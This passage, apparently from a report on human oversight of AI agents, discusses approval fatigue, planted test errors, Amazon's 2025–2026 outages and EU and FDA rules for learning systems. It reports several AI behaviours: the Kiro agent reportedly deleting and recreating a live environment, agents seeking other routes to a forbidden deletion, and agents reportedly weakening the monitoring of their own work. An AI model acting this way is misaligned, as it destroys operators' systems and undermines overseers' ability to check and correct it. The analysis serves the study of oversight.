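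Approval rates can do more damage if developers use them to train the agent. *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* (Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi, 2026) describes a feedback loop in which tired reviewers approve whatever sounds confident. If developers count those approvals as successes, training favours short, smooth summaries that discourage close reading and give the next reviewers even less information. For example, careful reviewers might approve 90 percent of detailed plans and 80 percent of vague ones, while tired reviewers might approve 90 percent of detailed plans and 97 percent of vague ones. Training on the tired reviewers' approvals would then reward vagueness.

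The position paper presents the loop as a possibility and reports no experiment that demonstrates it. It argues more broadly that "oversight degrades the overseer", because long use of AI weakens the attention and expertise that supervision needs. Some of its evidence is indirect. For instance, one study found lower brain connectivity in people who wrote essays with a language model, but it didn't test whether they could supervise one.

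Mitchell and colleagues consider the objection that people will adapt to agents, as they did to search engines. They answer that a search engine returns results for a person to evaluate, while an agent takes actions that the person must authorise, often in the middle of a long plan. The rising interruption rate suggests that people adapt somewhat, but the 2010 review gives little reason to expect experience alone to solve the problem.

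### Fewer and weightier approvals

The website Hyrax reports that Claude Code's users approve nearly all individual requests but reject 39 percent of the plans the agent proposes. It concludes that developers read plans carefully and approve individual requests without much scrutiny. That is plausible, but the two figures don't measure the same thing, because a developer may reject a harmless plan when she wants a different feature.

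Mitchell and colleagues recommend fewer interruptions, with related actions grouped so that a person can review them together. Automatic checks would handle whatever needs no judgement. In the invented example, a filter might flag 89 percent of harmful requests and 2 percent of harmless ones. The reviewer would then see about six requests a day instead of 200, and nearly a third of them would be harmful. If she caught 90 percent of the harmful ones she saw, about 0.4 harmful requests a day would get through, compared with 1.2 if she read all 200 and caught 40 percent.

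But she could no longer catch anything the filter missed. If the software blocked everything it flagged, only 0.22 harmful requests a day would get through. She would mainly be releasing the four harmless requests, though she would occasionally release a harmful one too. That can be useful, but an owner would be wrong to call it a second layer of safety.

Reviewing a plan has a similar weakness. Mitchell and colleagues cite research in which experienced developers treated an agent's plan as a reliable guide to what it would do. If the agent later departs from the plan, reviewing it beforehand won't reveal that. Detecting the departure requires comparing the plan with the record of actions afterwards, and software can do much of this.

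### Planted errors

Since approval rates reveal so little, an owner could plant known errors among the requests and count how many the reviewer catches. Mitchell and colleagues call these errors "canaries" and suggest that a reviewer who misses one should take a break, change tasks or get more training.

A small number of planted requests can reveal a serious problem. At one a day, a reviewer would see ten in two working weeks. A reviewer who catches 90 percent of planted requests would catch fewer than seven of the ten in only about one in 78 such tests, while one who catches 40 percent would catch seven or more in about one in 18. Distinguishing a reviewer who catches 17 percent from one who catches 5 percent would take many more planted requests.

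Bainbridge warned against making a computer fail more often in order to keep operators alert, because they would stop trusting it. Planted errors avoid some of this loss of trust if reviewers know that errors are being planted, learn afterwards which ones they were, and can't cause harm by approving them. The planted errors also have to resemble real ones, or reviewers will learn to spot only the planted ones.

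The results would show how well an employee pays attention, and Mitchell and colleagues warn that an employer could use them to judge her performance. A reviewer who fears a bad score might refuse every request that looks slightly odd. She would catch more planted errors but also block more useful work, so the owner should also count wrongly refused requests.

### Highlighting what needs attention

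When an operator monitors a display instead of approving requests, software can try to guide her attention. Klößner, Belo and colleagues (2026), in *Intelligent support for Human Oversight*, trained a policy to decide when to highlight information for someone supervising four delivery drones. The screen shows 32 facts, eight for each drone, such as battery level and whether a rotor works. Highlighting every possible problem could flood the operator with alarms, so the team used reinforcement learning to balance pointing out problems against overloading her.

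The reward subtracts points for every difference between the true state of the drones and what the user believes. A failed rotor that she thinks is working costs 100 points per time step, and each highlight costs 500. If she would look at the rotor after four steps anyway, leaving it unmarked costs 400. Marking it for one step costs at least 500, so the policy should show no highlight. If she would take eight steps to notice, marking it is probably worthwhile. (The numbers of steps are invented.)

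The policy may therefore show no alert about a failed rotor because it predicts that she will look there soon. If the prediction is wrong, she learns of the failure late. The model also assumes that once she looks at a symbol, she knows its value. Bainbridge's operators wrote down numbers without noticing them, which is a good reason to doubt that assumption.

Klößner and colleagues used a simulated user throughout. In their preliminary tests, the policy often highlighted critical situations, but it sometimes didn't when a highlight would probably have helped. They plan to test the policy with real people. It might be better than a fixed rule, such as highlighting every critical event for five seconds, but an operator can learn what a fixed rule leaves out.

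Faas and colleagues gave supervisors more control. They made six changes to an interface for university tutors. One was a filter that let the tutors choose which conversations to review, which made the work more stimulating. Another let them share their work with one another, and they valued the sense of community. Neither change removed their doubts about whether their comments mattered.

The study used weekly meetings, two rounds of workshops and four questionnaires to track how the tutors experienced the work over a whole term, which short experiments can't do. It had no comparison group and didn't measure whether the tutors found more errors with the new interface. More interesting work may well keep people attentive for longer, but that still needs a test with known errors.

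### A threshold or a gradual decline

The experiments fit a gradual decline in people's usefulness better than de Lemos's point of no return, which suggests that people stop being useful at a particular stage. The decline may steepen when software begins to choose actions. Onnasch and colleagues found no threshold below which automation improved routine performance without worsening performance after a failure. They therefore rejected the simple advice that a medium degree of automation is best. Where it matters that people can take over by hand, they recommended keeping them involved in choosing and carrying out actions.

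Anthropic's test shows a decline from about 17 percent to 5 percent within a single session. Two figures aren't enough to tell whether attention fell steadily or dropped suddenly. The shift towards automatic approval doesn't resolve this either, because it took place over hundreds of sessions and was a change in what people chose to supervise.

A single threshold would also require a single scale of automation, which real systems don't have. Jamieson and Skraaning describe airlines that wrote policies using fixed levels of automation and later dropped them, because pilots can switch on the autopilot, the automatic throttle and other functions in different combinations. A web shop might let software add servers without approval but require a person to close a region. Its operator could catch errors in one kind of decision but miss them in the other, so the owner would need to test each kind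 with its own planted errors.

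## Amazon's cloud and shop outages, 2025 to 2026

Amazon runs a large web shop and a cloud division, Amazon Web Services (AWS), that many other companies' software depends on. In late 2025 some Amazon engineers let a coding agent change a live system without close supervision. After several outages, the first of which did not involve AI, the company tightened its checks. In June 2026 one of its senior security engineers argued publicly that repeated human approval fails.

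### An empty address in October 2025

Programs find each other through the domain name system (DNS), which turns a name into numerical addresses. DynamoDB, a database service that many other AWS services rely on, has hundreds of thousands of DNS records, which change whenever load balancers fail or AWS adds capacity. AWS's *Summary of the Amazon DynamoDB Service Disruption* describes the automation that keeps the records up to date.

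A program called the DNS Planner monitors the load balancers and regularly writes a new plan for distributing traffic among them. Three copies of a second program, the DNS Enactor, independently look for new plans and apply them. Together these programs work as a MAPE-K loop, though they aren't called one. The Planner handles monitoring, analysis and planning, the Enactors handle execution, and the stored plans are part of the shared knowledge. The loop follows written rules and does not learn.

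On the night of 19 October 2025, it failed in the Northern Virginia region:

1. One Enactor checked that its plan was newer than the one in use, then met unusually long delays while applying it.
2. Meanwhile the Planner wrote many newer plans, and a second Enactor quickly applied one of them.
3. The slow Enactor, whose check was now out of date, wrote its old plan over the new one for DynamoDB's main regional address.
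4. The second Enactor's clean-up routine deleted that old plan, although it was now the one in use.

At 11:48 p.m. Pacific time the address became empty, and programs that needed DynamoDB could no longer connect. The deletion also left the records in a state that stopped every Enactor from applying another plan, so people had to repair the records by hand. Engineers traced the fault to DNS after 50 minutes and restored them all by 2:25 a.m.

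Having a person approve each plan would probably not have prevented this outage. The Planner had written both plans correctly, and deleting old plans was routine. The fault was in the order of events, which nobody could have seen by reading one plan at a time.

When the records were restored, the software that manages the physical servers behind EC2, AWS's service for renting computers, had lost contact with many of them. It tried to re-establish so many connections at once that the attempts timed out and rejoined the queue. AWS had no established procedure for this. Engineers tried several remedies before they slowed the incoming work and began restarting selected machines at 4:14 a.m. By 5:28 the software had regained contact with all the servers. Like Bainbridge's operators, the engineers had to do a rare and difficult job that they had not practised.

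Later that morning, an automatic safeguard worsened the outage. Software that tests load balancers was removing working ones from service because the tests failed when some newly started machines had not yet received their network settings. AWS's monitoring detected the problem at 6:52 a.m. At 9:36 engineers turned off the automatic removal, and the healthy capacity returned. The engineers were on the loop and had a working switch, but after that detection they needed 2 hours and 44 minutes to diagnose the problem and use the switch.

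AWS then disabled the Planner and the Enactors worldwide until it could fix the fault and add protection against incorrect plans. It also decided to limit how much capacity a single load balancer can remove when tests fail, a small safety envelope like the one around Google's cooling controller. Because people had written the rules, engineers could reconstruct the failure step by step and identify the stale check. If the software had been following a learned policy, they might have known only that it had made a bad choice.

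### Two accounts of what Kiro did

In July 2025 AWS launched Kiro, a coding agent that plans the steps of a task an engineer describes and can carry them out. In February 2026 the *Financial Times* reported that engineers had let Kiro make changes to a customer-facing system in mid-December, and that the agent had decided to "delete and recreate the environment". A 13-hour interruption followed. The newspaper cited four people familiar with the matter, according to The Decoder's *AWS AI coding tool decided to "delete and recreate" a customer-facing system*. A senior AWS employee told the paper that there had been at least two such outages, which the employee called "small but entirely foreseeable", and that the engineers had let the agent resolve an issue without intervention.

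Amazon blamed user error, in the form of a misconfigured role (a set of permissions). The company told the newspaper that the engineer had "broader permissions than expected", and called the involvement of AI tools a coincidence. The interruption affected only Cost Explorer, a service that shows customers what they spend on AWS, in one of 39 regions, and Amazon said it had received no customer inquiries about it. In CRN's *AWS Outage Was ‘Not AI’ Caused Via Kiro Coding Tool, Amazon Confirms*, a spokesperson said that Kiro requests authorisation before any action by default, and that users configure which actions it can take.

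The two sides also disagreed about where in Amazon the second outage had happened. Amazon called the claim that it had affected AWS "entirely false", and a spokesperson later told GeekWire that the event had happened elsewhere within the company.

The two accounts of the December outage are more compatible than the angry exchange suggests. TechTarget's *AWS Kiro 'user error' reflects common AI coding review gap* points out that Amazon's public statement neither confirmed nor denied that the agent had deleted the environment. The agent may have chosen a destructive plan that a badly configured role then allowed.

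Amazon is right that a person with the same role could have deleted the environment by hand, but an engineer who wanted to fix a billing tool would probably have hesitated before deleting the live system. Amazon also said it had seen no evidence that mistakes were more common with AI tools, but outsiders can't check this without knowing how many changes agents and people each make and how many go wrong.

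Kiro's default setting, which is to request authorisation, doesn't establish whether a person approved its actions either. The engineer may have turned off the requests, leaving nobody to check what Kiro did, or may have approved them, in which case human oversight didn't prevent the outage. Amazon's statements are compatible with both possibilities, though the senior employee's remark suggests the first.

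The *Financial Times* also reported that AWS treated its AI tools as an extension of the engineer, with the same permissions, and that the engineers in both incidents had not needed the second person's approval that AWS would normally require. Amazon's safeguards after December included mandatory peer review for access to production (live) systems. This added a second person who had not asked for the change and had less reason to want it finished quickly.

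Kyler Middleton, an engineer at the healthcare technology company Veradigm, told TechTarget that engineers generally shouldn't be able to run commands on live systems, with or without AI. Leaving checks to each developer's discretion works badly. SonarSource, which sells code-checking software, surveyed 1,100 developers and found that 96 percent did not trust AI-generated code to work correctly, but only 48 percent always checked it before adding it to a project.

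### Lost orders in March 2026

Three months after the Kiro incident, Amazon's shop had four severe outages in one week, according to *Amazon puts humans further back in the loop* (Roytburg, 2026), which cites the *Financial Times*. NDTV reported figures for two of them from internal documents obtained by *Business Insider*. On 2 March customers saw wrong delivery times at checkout, and Amazon lost 120,000 orders. Amazon's AI assistant, Q, was one of the causes. On 5 March shoppers could not check out or see prices for about six hours, and Amazon lost 6.3 million orders. Someone had changed a live system without following the formal documentation and approval process.

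Dave Treadwell, the senior vice president responsible for the shop's infrastructure, put the outages on the agenda of a weekly operations meeting. The *Financial Times* saw two versions of the briefing document. The first listed "GenAI-assisted changes" as a factor in a series of incidents going back to the third quarter of 2025, but this reference was removed from the second. The newspaper also reported a new rule requiring senior engineers to sign off AI-assisted changes by junior and mid-level engineers. *‘Proceed with caution’* (Rogelberg, 2026) attributes the rule to an email from Treadwell and includes Amazon's denial that it exists.

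Amazon published a correction calling reports of new approval requirements for engineers working with AI tools "false". It said only one of the outages had involved an AI tool and none had involved AI-written code. In that case, an engineer had followed inaccurate advice that the tool had inferred from an outdated internal wiki. Amazon added that the *Financial Times* had corrected some of its initial claims.

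Even so, the documents that *Business Insider* obtained describe stricter rules for changing about 335 "Tier-1" systems, which directly affect customers. For 90 days, engineers who changed these systems had to have two people review their work, record the change in an approval tool and pass automated checks. Treadwell called this "controlled friction". Canadian Occupational Safety's *Amazon imposes 90 day ‘code safety reset’ after outages* reports both these measures and Amazon's denial of the sign-off rule. They can both be true, because the 90-day rules applied to changes to Tier-1 systems whether or not the engineer had used AI.

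That is also the better way to decide which changes need sign-off. If Amazon is right that only one outage involved AI, the 5 March outage did not, and a sign-off rule for AI-assisted changes would have missed it. Amazon lost more than fifty times as many orders that day as on 2 March.

It might have missed the smaller one too. An engineer was already in the loop on 2 March, and she made an error of commission by following the machine's bad advice. A senior colleague would have caught the error only if she had known the wiki was out of date or had taken the time to check.

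Requiring two reviewers helps less if they rely on each other. For example, if one reviewer catches 60 percent of bad changes and a second, working independently, catches 60 percent of the rest, 16 percent get through. But if the second is less careful because a colleague has already approved the change, and catches only 20 percent of the rest, 32 percent get through.

Reviewers also need time. Last Week in AWS, a newsletter, objected that mandatory peer review requires the people Amazon had been laying off. The company cut about 14,000 corporate jobs in October 2025 and 16,000 more in January 2026. Roytburg describes the October cuts as mostly middle managers, so they may have removed few code reviewers. But AI tools had increased the amount of code engineers produced. If the number of changes doubles and the number of reviewers stays the same, reviewers have half as much time for each change.

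### Brandwine's objection to repeated approval

In June 2026 Eric Brandwine, a vice president and distinguished engineer at Amazon Security, told *The Register* that a human in the loop isn't necessarily the gold standard. He based his argument on the "normalization of deviance", in which people take a shortcut, nothing terrible happens, and the shortcut becomes normal practice. The Next Web's *Amazon says human-in-the-loop AI oversight is failing* summarises the interview.

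He gives the example of a nurse who responds to every alarm on her first day, becomes less disciplined after weeks of false alarms, and eventually misses a real emergency. Similarly, he expects someone who has to approve an agent's actions repeatedly to do a good job at first and "pretty quickly" a poor one. This agrees with Anthropic's measurements of approval fatigue, except that Anthropic's testers did a poor job from the start.

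Brandwine would replace repeated approval with "accountability end to end". Every agent at Amazon has its own identity, so a log records that an agent did something on behalf of Eric, instead of recording that Eric did it. Whoever deployed an agent answers for any outage that its scripts cause. Three layers of permissions limit what the agent can do:

| Layer | What it does |
|---|---|
| Static guardrails | Prohibit destructive actions |
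| Maximum privileges | Set the most that a particular agent may ever do |
| Task-specific policies | Narrow this further to fit the task and what the user wants |

Brandwine also described a fault that closely resembles Kiro's reported behaviour. An agent that has to upgrade a database may keep trying to delete and recreate it, even when no attacker has misled it. If the agent is told only that it lacks permission, it looks for another way to delete the database. Brandwine said that Amazon gets "dramatically better results" by explaining to the agent that the deletion would disrupt a live system, though The Next Web gives no figures.

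In *Four security principles for agentic AI systems*, a post on its advice to the American standards agency NIST, AWS is more cautious about such instructions. Because a language model can't reliably enforce limits on itself, AWS wants the main controls outside the agent, where they work whatever the model concludes. The two positions are compatible, since an explanation can reduce how often an agent tries something forbidden and an outside control stops the remaining attempts.

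The post also says a person should make the final decision when an action could change valuable live data, move money or send sensitive information outside the company. For routine, low-risk actions, AWS advises against human approval because it becomes a reflex and shifts liability to people who were "placed in a position to fail". IBM has made a similar complaint about putting humans in the loop, calling the practice "liability laundering".

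### Where the judgement goes

Amazon says the December interruption happened because a role had the wrong permissions. Brandwine's alternative also depends on people setting permissions correctly, so it is open to the same mistake. His proposal moves the judgement from the person who approves an action to the people who decide, perhaps months earlier, which actions the agent may take.

Comparing the two approaches on the four outages gives a mixed result. The answers below are my own estimates from the published accounts.

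| Outage | Would approving each change have helped? | Would narrower permissions have helped? |
|---|---|---|
| October 2025: empty DNS record | Probably not, since each plan looked valid | Only with a rule protecting the plan in use |
| December 2025: Cost Explorer | Yes, if the reviewer had read the request | Yes, if the role had excluded deletion |
| 2 March 2026: wrong delivery times | Only if the reviewer had doubted the wiki | They might have limited the damage |
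| 5 March 2026: lost orders | Perhaps, but somebody had skipped the process | Yes, if the system had refused unapproved changes |

People can write permissions without time pressure, have several colleagues check them, and test them before an agent starts work. Permissions also work as well at the end of a shift as at the start. If they prevent an agent from deleting a live database, they still do so when its supervisor is tired.

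But it is hard to define a destructive action in advance. In October, deleting an old plan was useful housekeeping until that plan came into use, and then the same command emptied DynamoDB's address record. Deleting a test environment is equally routine. A guardrail has to tell these cases apart by their circumstances, which somebody has to anticipate. With the task-specific policies, if software infers what the user wants and writes the permissions from that, another machine is making part of the judgement.

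Normalization of deviance can also affect permissions. Brandwine acknowledges that employees want powerful agents with broad access, while security teams want narrow permissions. An engineer whose agent keeps stopping may ask for an exception, and if nothing goes wrong, the exception stays. After a year of such exceptions, the agent may have much the same access as its user. A company could make each exception expire after a week unless someone justifies it again, but people would then be back to approving repeated requests, though less often.

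*AWS greenlights autonomous AI agents to take control* (Wheatley, 2026) describes a newer AWS product that would make the limits firmer. AWS Greenlight, released as a preview on 1 December 2026, lets customers write rules for their agents and uses mathematical logic to prove that the agents will stay within them. A proof can cover every case, including those nobody would have thought to test. This removes one reason to have a person approve each action, but customers still have to decide what the rules should be. If a rule forbids deleting any environment on a list of live systems, and somebody has left Cost Explorer off the list, the agent could delete Cost Explorer even though the proof is correct.

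Accountability also moves judgement, because an engineer who will have to answer for an outage has good reason to choose the agent's task and permissions carefully. Holding her accountable is fair if she controls them. If a security team set the permissions and the agent took a route she couldn't have predicted, she is in as bad a position as the tired reviewer whom AWS wants to protect from blame. Accountability also comes after the damage, which is too late for some actions.

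AWS wants companies to loosen human approval only as evidence builds up. For each type of operation, a company would record what the agent recommended, what the person decided and what happened. If these agree for long enough, the company can review actions afterwards instead of approving them beforehand, and may eventually let the agent work alone. The company should restore human checks if results get worse, and some limits would remain for the foreseeable future.

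The record of human decisions is weak evidence that an agent can work unsupervised, because a reviewer who approves everything agrees with the agent perfectly. The worst supervision would therefore seem to justify ending supervision most strongly. Recording outcomes helps, but rare disasters take a long time to appear. If an operation goes badly wrong once in 2,000 times, there is a 78 percent chance that the first 500 will all go well. Before counting agreement as evidence, a company could plant known errors among the recommendations to see whether reviewers catch them.

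### Agents that answer the alarm

Kiro is only a partial example of self-adaptive software. An engineer notices a problem and calls the agent, which plans and executes a change and then stops. Nothing in this arrangement monitors the system continuously, as a managing system would. The DNS Planner and Enactors do run in a continuous loop, but they follow written rules. Amazon's outages therefore provide evidence about automatic loops and about agents that choose their own actions, but no direct evidence about systems that combine the two.

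By late 2026 companies were building that combination. One workshop at AWS's annual conference taught engineers to build three agents, according to session descriptions in *The re:Invent 2026 Attendee Guide* (Bhat, 2026). When an application produces errors, one agent looks for the cause and another applies the fix. If the errors suggest a problem with a whole group of data centres, the second agent must consult the third before acting. The workshop's organisers wrote that most AI agents still only report the cause and leave engineers "to act under pressure". This suggests that in most companies a person still made the repair.

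NeuBird AI went further, introducing a product at the conference that puts an agent in charge of incident response and calls in people when it needs their judgement. In *AI agents take over incident command as alerts grow* (Stevens, 2026), the company's president, Venkat Ramakrishnan, says that some customers had been receiving millions of alerts a day, and that one used a chat channel of 900 people just to sort out incidents. No team could read that many alerts, so some automatic filtering is unavoidable.

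Ramakrishnan also says that the agent can find a security patch and help roll it out under the customer's "approvals and gates" in milliseconds to seconds. This is a vendor's claim. Nobody can read and approve a patch in milliseconds, so either the figure leaves out the wait for a person, or the gates are rules that somebody wrote earlier.

When an agent decides which problems need a person, people depend on records and alarms that the agent could affect. In its principles, AWS compares this to letting employees edit their own audit logs, and requires companies to protect monitoring systems from the agents being monitored. In October 2026, OpenAI reported that some of its agents had taken routine instructions as permission to weaken the monitoring of their own work. A rule that stops an agent from deleting a database should therefore also stop it from changing the log that would record the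 attempt.

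## European and American rules for systems that go on learning

No regulator has to approve the software that manages a web shop's servers, so Amazon could decide for itself how strictly to check changes. But a regulator or an independent body usually has to approve a medical device before it can be sold, on the assumption that later copies will work like the one it assessed. That assumption fails if the device's software keeps learning. If every change needed a new approval, the software could hardly learn at all, but if none did, the device in use would soon differ from the one that was approved.

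A hypothetical insulin pump measures its wearer's blood glucose every five minutes and calculates how much insulin to give her. The dose depends on her correction factor, the amount one unit of insulin lowers her glucose. Her doctor initially sets it at 50 milligrams per decilitre, and the pump revises it each night using her recent readings. A nurse at her clinic supervises the pump.

### What an overseer must be able to do

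Most of the duties in the European Union's AI Act apply to "high-risk" systems. A system is high-risk if it is part of a product that already needs safety checks, such as a medical device, or if it is used for a purpose the Act lists, such as recruitment. The pump is high-risk because a wrong dose can kill and the device needs an outside assessment. Its maker is the "provider" and the clinic is the "deployer".

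Under Article 14, the provider must design the system so that people can oversee it effectively while it is in use. The current wording, on the European Commission's *Article 14* page, requires that the people assigned to this job can:

- understand the system's abilities and limits, and notice faults and unexpected behaviour;
- stay aware of automation bias;
- interpret the output correctly;
- decide not to use the system, or override or reverse its output;
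- intervene, or stop the system in a safe state.

Reversing a change and stopping safely are harder for an insulin pump than for a web shop. The nurse can restore last week's correction factor, but she can't remove insulin already in the patient's body. Switching the pump off is dangerous too, because the patient needs some insulin all day. A safe state would be a fixed programme written by the patient's doctor, much like the written rules that took over when Google's cooling controller was off.

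Article 14 mostly describes a human on the loop. It requires prior human approval only for remote biometric identification, such as recognising faces in a crowd, where two competent people must separately confirm a match before anyone acts on it. EU or national law can waive this requirement for police and border control. Separate confirmation matters because reviewers may otherwise rely on each other.

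The oversight must also suit the system's risks, its context and its level of autonomy. This makes greater autonomy a reason for more oversight, contrary to de Lemos's argument.

### Changes fixed in advance

Under the Act, a "substantial modification" requires a new assessment. The European Commission's *Recital 128* describes this as any change that may affect whether the system complies with the Act, such as a new software architecture, or a change in the system's intended purpose. The European Commission's *Article 43* page sets out an exception for systems that continue to learn. A change does not count as substantial if the provider determined it in advance, at the first assessment, and included it in the technical documentation.

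The assessor therefore approves a range of possible pumps. Suppose the maker lets the correction factor move between 40 and 60. The patient's glucose is 200, the target is 100, and her true factor is still 50, so she needs 2 units of insulin. If the pump has wrongly learned a factor of 40, it gives 2.5 units and her glucose falls to 75, just above the usual threshold of 70 for low blood sugar. With a factor of 30, it would give 3.3 units and her glucose would fall to about 33, which is an emergency. The assessor can check this calculation without knowing what the pump will learn.

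The wording of the limit matters. If the maker instead allowed the factor to move by up to 5 percent a night, each change would look harmless, but ten reductions in a row would take it from 50 to 30.

Article 15 also requires the provider to address feedback loops, in which a system's biased outputs influence the data it later learns from. The provider must eliminate this risk or reduce it as far as possible, according to the European Commission's *Article 15* page. Suppose the pump gives too much insulin. The patient feels faint and eats some sweets without recording them, and her glucose rises sharply. The pump detects a high reading after a large dose, calculates that insulin has little effect on her, and lowers the factor, which makes her next dose larger still. The maker could break the loop by excluding data from the hours after any low reading from the learning data.

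The phrase "as far as possible" in Article 15 leaves much room for dispute. In *Robustness and Cybersecurity in the EU Artificial Intelligence Act*, Nolte, Rateike and Finck (2025) identify legal challenges and shortcomings in the article and use recent machine-learning research to examine how hard its requirements may be to implement.

### The FDA's change control plans

The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA), which regulates medical devices, handles the same problem with predetermined change control plans. Congress gave these a specific legal basis in December 2022. A device's maker submits a plan with its application to sell the device. Once the FDA has authorised both, the maker can make the planned changes without applying again.

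The FDA's current guidance, *Marketing Submission Recommendations for a Predetermined Change Control Plan* (2025), recommends that a plan cover the changes, the method for making them and their likely effects. The previous edition (2024) names these three parts. The right-hand column shows how they apply to the invented pump.

| Part of the plan | What the maker describes | For the pump |
|---|---|---|
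| Description of modifications | The specific changes and the performance expected | Nightly changes to the correction factor, between 40 and 60 |
| Modification protocol | Data, retraining, tests with pass marks, and how updates reach users | Learn from 14 days of readings, and adopt the new factor only if it predicts three other days better than the old one |
| Impact assessment | Benefits, risks and ways to reduce the risks | A wrong factor could cause low blood sugar, so the range stops at 40 |

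The 2024 edition bars makers from testing software on data used to train it. Test data should generally come from several sites that supplied no training data, and should typically represent the intended patients in age, sex, race and severity of disease. A maker that trained its software on data from three city clinics would therefore generally need test data from several other sites.

That works for testing the learning method before the pump goes on sale. It can't fully test the factor the pump learns tonight for one patient, because only her own readings show how she responds to insulin. Three days of readings are few, and the pump repeats the test every night. If the pump proposes a harmful change every night and each has a 5 percent chance of passing, there is a 79 percent chance that at least one will pass within 30 nights. The fixed range has to limit the damage when that happens.

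FDA plans can cover both changes that software makes automatically and changes that someone at the company must review or decide on each time. With automatic updates, the people who wrote and authorised the plan may have made the last human decision years earlier, as with the permissions that Amazon sets for its agents.

Changes outside the plan follow the ordinary rules. For many devices, the maker needs a new submission if a change could significantly affect safety or effectiveness, or if it substantially alters the intended use. For devices that need premarket approval, the FDA's strictest route, any effect on safety or effectiveness is generally enough to require one. The 2025 guidance includes a flowchart to help makers decide (Brown and Szewczyk, 2025, *FDA Issues Guidance on AI for Medical Devices*).

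Makers often get FDA clearance by showing that a new device is substantially equivalent to one already on the market. If the older device has changed under a plan, they must compare the new one with the version from before those changes. Without this rule, a device could be cleared for matching changes that the FDA had never examined in their final form, and such changes could accumulate from one product to the next.

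### Four changes to the same pump

The maker might change the pump in four ways after it goes on sale. The European column assumes that the AI Act's duties already apply to the pump.

| Change | European Union | United States |
|---|---|---|
| The pump moves the factor from 50 to 46 overnight | No new assessment | No new submission |
| The maker widens the range to 30–70 | New assessment, because the risk of overdose rises | New submission |
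| The maker installs a new model that also uses heart rate | New assessment if it may affect compliance, as a new architecture probably would | New submission if it could significantly affect safety, unless the plan covered it |
| The maker offers an adult pump for young children | New assessment, because the purpose has changed | New submission |

The results are similar, but the rules differ in legal force and detail. The European exception is binding law, and a single sentence sets its conditions. The FDA's guidance describes a plan in detail, but its recommendations are not binding, so a maker may propose another approach that meets the legal requirements. The FDA then decides whether to authorise the maker's plan.

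Neither set of rules requires the nurse to approve the overnight change. She could still miss a bad change within the authorised range, so the maker also has to decide which changes should trigger an alert.

### Later dates and older systems

The duties in Articles 14 and 15 do not apply yet. *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) postponed them because technical standards and national authorities weren't ready. They will apply from 2 December 2027 to systems for the high-risk purposes listed in the Act, and from 2 August 2028 to AI in regulated products such as the pump.

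Systems already on the market by then are exempt until their design changes significantly. The exemption covers a whole model, so if the maker lawfully sells one pump in July 2028, it can keep selling identical pumps. Systems intended for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030 even if their design has not changed.

The regulation doesn't specify whether changes that software learns count as changes in design. They seem unlikely to count when they stay within the range the designers chose. In that case, a pump put on the market in July 2028 could adjust itself every night for ten years without Article 14 ever applying, though medical-device law would still cover it. A maker might also hesitate to redesign the pump to make supervision easier, because a significant redesign would end the exemption.

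### What a mining truck would need

Article 14 describes what people must be able to do, and engineers have to build equipment and software that make it possible. *Trustworthy “blackbox” Self-Adaptive Systems*, a short 2023 paper by Cabrero-Daniel, Fazelidehkordi and Ratushniak, proposes a framework for doing this in semi-autonomous mining vehicles that a remote operator supervises. They based it on EU ethics guidelines and a draft of the Act, but didn't build or test anything. The table applies their four headings to a truck and adds some details.

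| Heading | What engineers would have to provide |
|---|---|
| Robustness | Varied, reliable training data, including dust and bad weather, and regular tests against goals that people at the mine choose |
| Human oversight | A control station where the operator can monitor and override the truck at any time, and sensors that detect whether she is paying attention |
| Transparency | A display that explains the truck's current limits in terms she understands |
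| Accountability | Records that let outside investigators trace a decision back to the input data |

Cabrero-Daniel and colleagues also suggest that the truck hand control to a person when its software has low confidence. An operator might need eight seconds to find the right screen and understand the situation, and a truck travelling at 36 kilometres an hour covers 80 metres in that time. The truck therefore has to slow down by itself before it calls the operator, and it needs a safe place to stop, because a halt on a blind bend could cause a collision.

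The operator's workload is also part of the design. If she supervises ten trucks and each calls her twice an hour for three minutes, the calls fill the whole hour, and whenever two trucks call at once, one has to wait. Engineers could let the trucks call only when their confidence is even lower, but then the trucks would handle more of the doubtful situations alone. Or the mine could assign fewer trucks to each operator. A requirement that she can override any truck "at all times" therefore also limits how many trucks she can supervise.

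The paper's example of a performance measure, the rate at which the mine moves ore, could work against this. Every handover slows a truck down, so a manager who watched only that rate would want fewer handovers. The mine would also need to measure how often a truck should have called for help and didn't.

The paper treats such vehicles as high-risk under the draft Act, but the 2026 amendments moved machinery out of the Act's main high-risk rules. The European Commission must instead add matching requirements to the EU's machinery regulation, to apply by 2 August 2028. Engineers designing a truck today know roughly what those requirements will cover, but don't have their final wording.

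### When the overseer misses the error

Article 14 is of little use if overseers can't catch errors, and Anthropic's testers caught only 13.6 percent of a programming agent's dangerous commands. The article's duty on automation bias looks especially weak, because it requires that overseers be able to remain aware of the bias, which the 2010 review found that neither training nor instructions prevent. A provider might claim to have met the duty by adding a warning to the manual, but the warning would probably change very little.

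A nurse who checks an insulin pump may do better than someone who reviews commands in a test, so nobody should apply the 13.6 percent figure to her. But the test shows that a person can have the relevant information on screen and the power to refuse, yet still let most of the dangerous actions through. The law could therefore do harm by making the nurse look responsible for errors that few people in her position would have caught.

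Article 14 of the EU AI Act places its main duty on the provider, who must design the system so that people can oversee it "effectively". If most trained nurses miss a dangerous correction factor on a pump's display, the design is faulty and the provider has to fix it. Oversight is also meant to deal in particular with risks that remain after the provider has met the Act's other requirements, such as accuracy, so the provider can't rely on it to make up for a poor model. Under Article 26, the deployer has separate duties to choose overseers with the necessary competence, training and authority, and to support them.

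This reply is right about who should carry the burden, but Article 14 has no test of whether oversight works. Although Article 15 requires the provider to declare the system's accuracy in its instructions, nothing in Article 14 requires a similar figure for how many errors overseers catch. The pump's maker could get this figure by planting errors in tests with nurses. Without it, an authority would find it hard to prove, before a patient came to harm, that oversight was ineffective.

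Engineers may also concentrate on the part that is easiest to build. The appliedAI Institute's *Human Oversight*, a guide for engineers, distinguishes making a system observable from making its overseer well informed. It links almost all its engineering practices, such as dashboard warnings, to observability. Anthropic's testers could already observe the commands, so better visibility alone would not have solved their problem.

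### Software outside these rules

Most software that manages cloud services falls outside both sets of rules. The FDA's plans apply only to medical devices. The AI Act's high-risk purposes include some uses in critical infrastructure, as the National Law Review notes, but in that field the Act covers only safety components. Under the 2026 amendments, AI used solely for purposes such as performance optimisation, efficiency or automation is not a safety component unless its failure would endanger health and safety.

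The web shop's software, which adds and removes servers, is therefore not high-risk. It could keep giving customers in one remote region slow pages without breaching Article 14. It could even create a feedback loop without breaching Article 15, as those customers leave and there is then less reason to serve their region. These duties are part of what Autili and colleagues call hard ethics, and they leave almost every decision about the shop's software to the owner's judgement.

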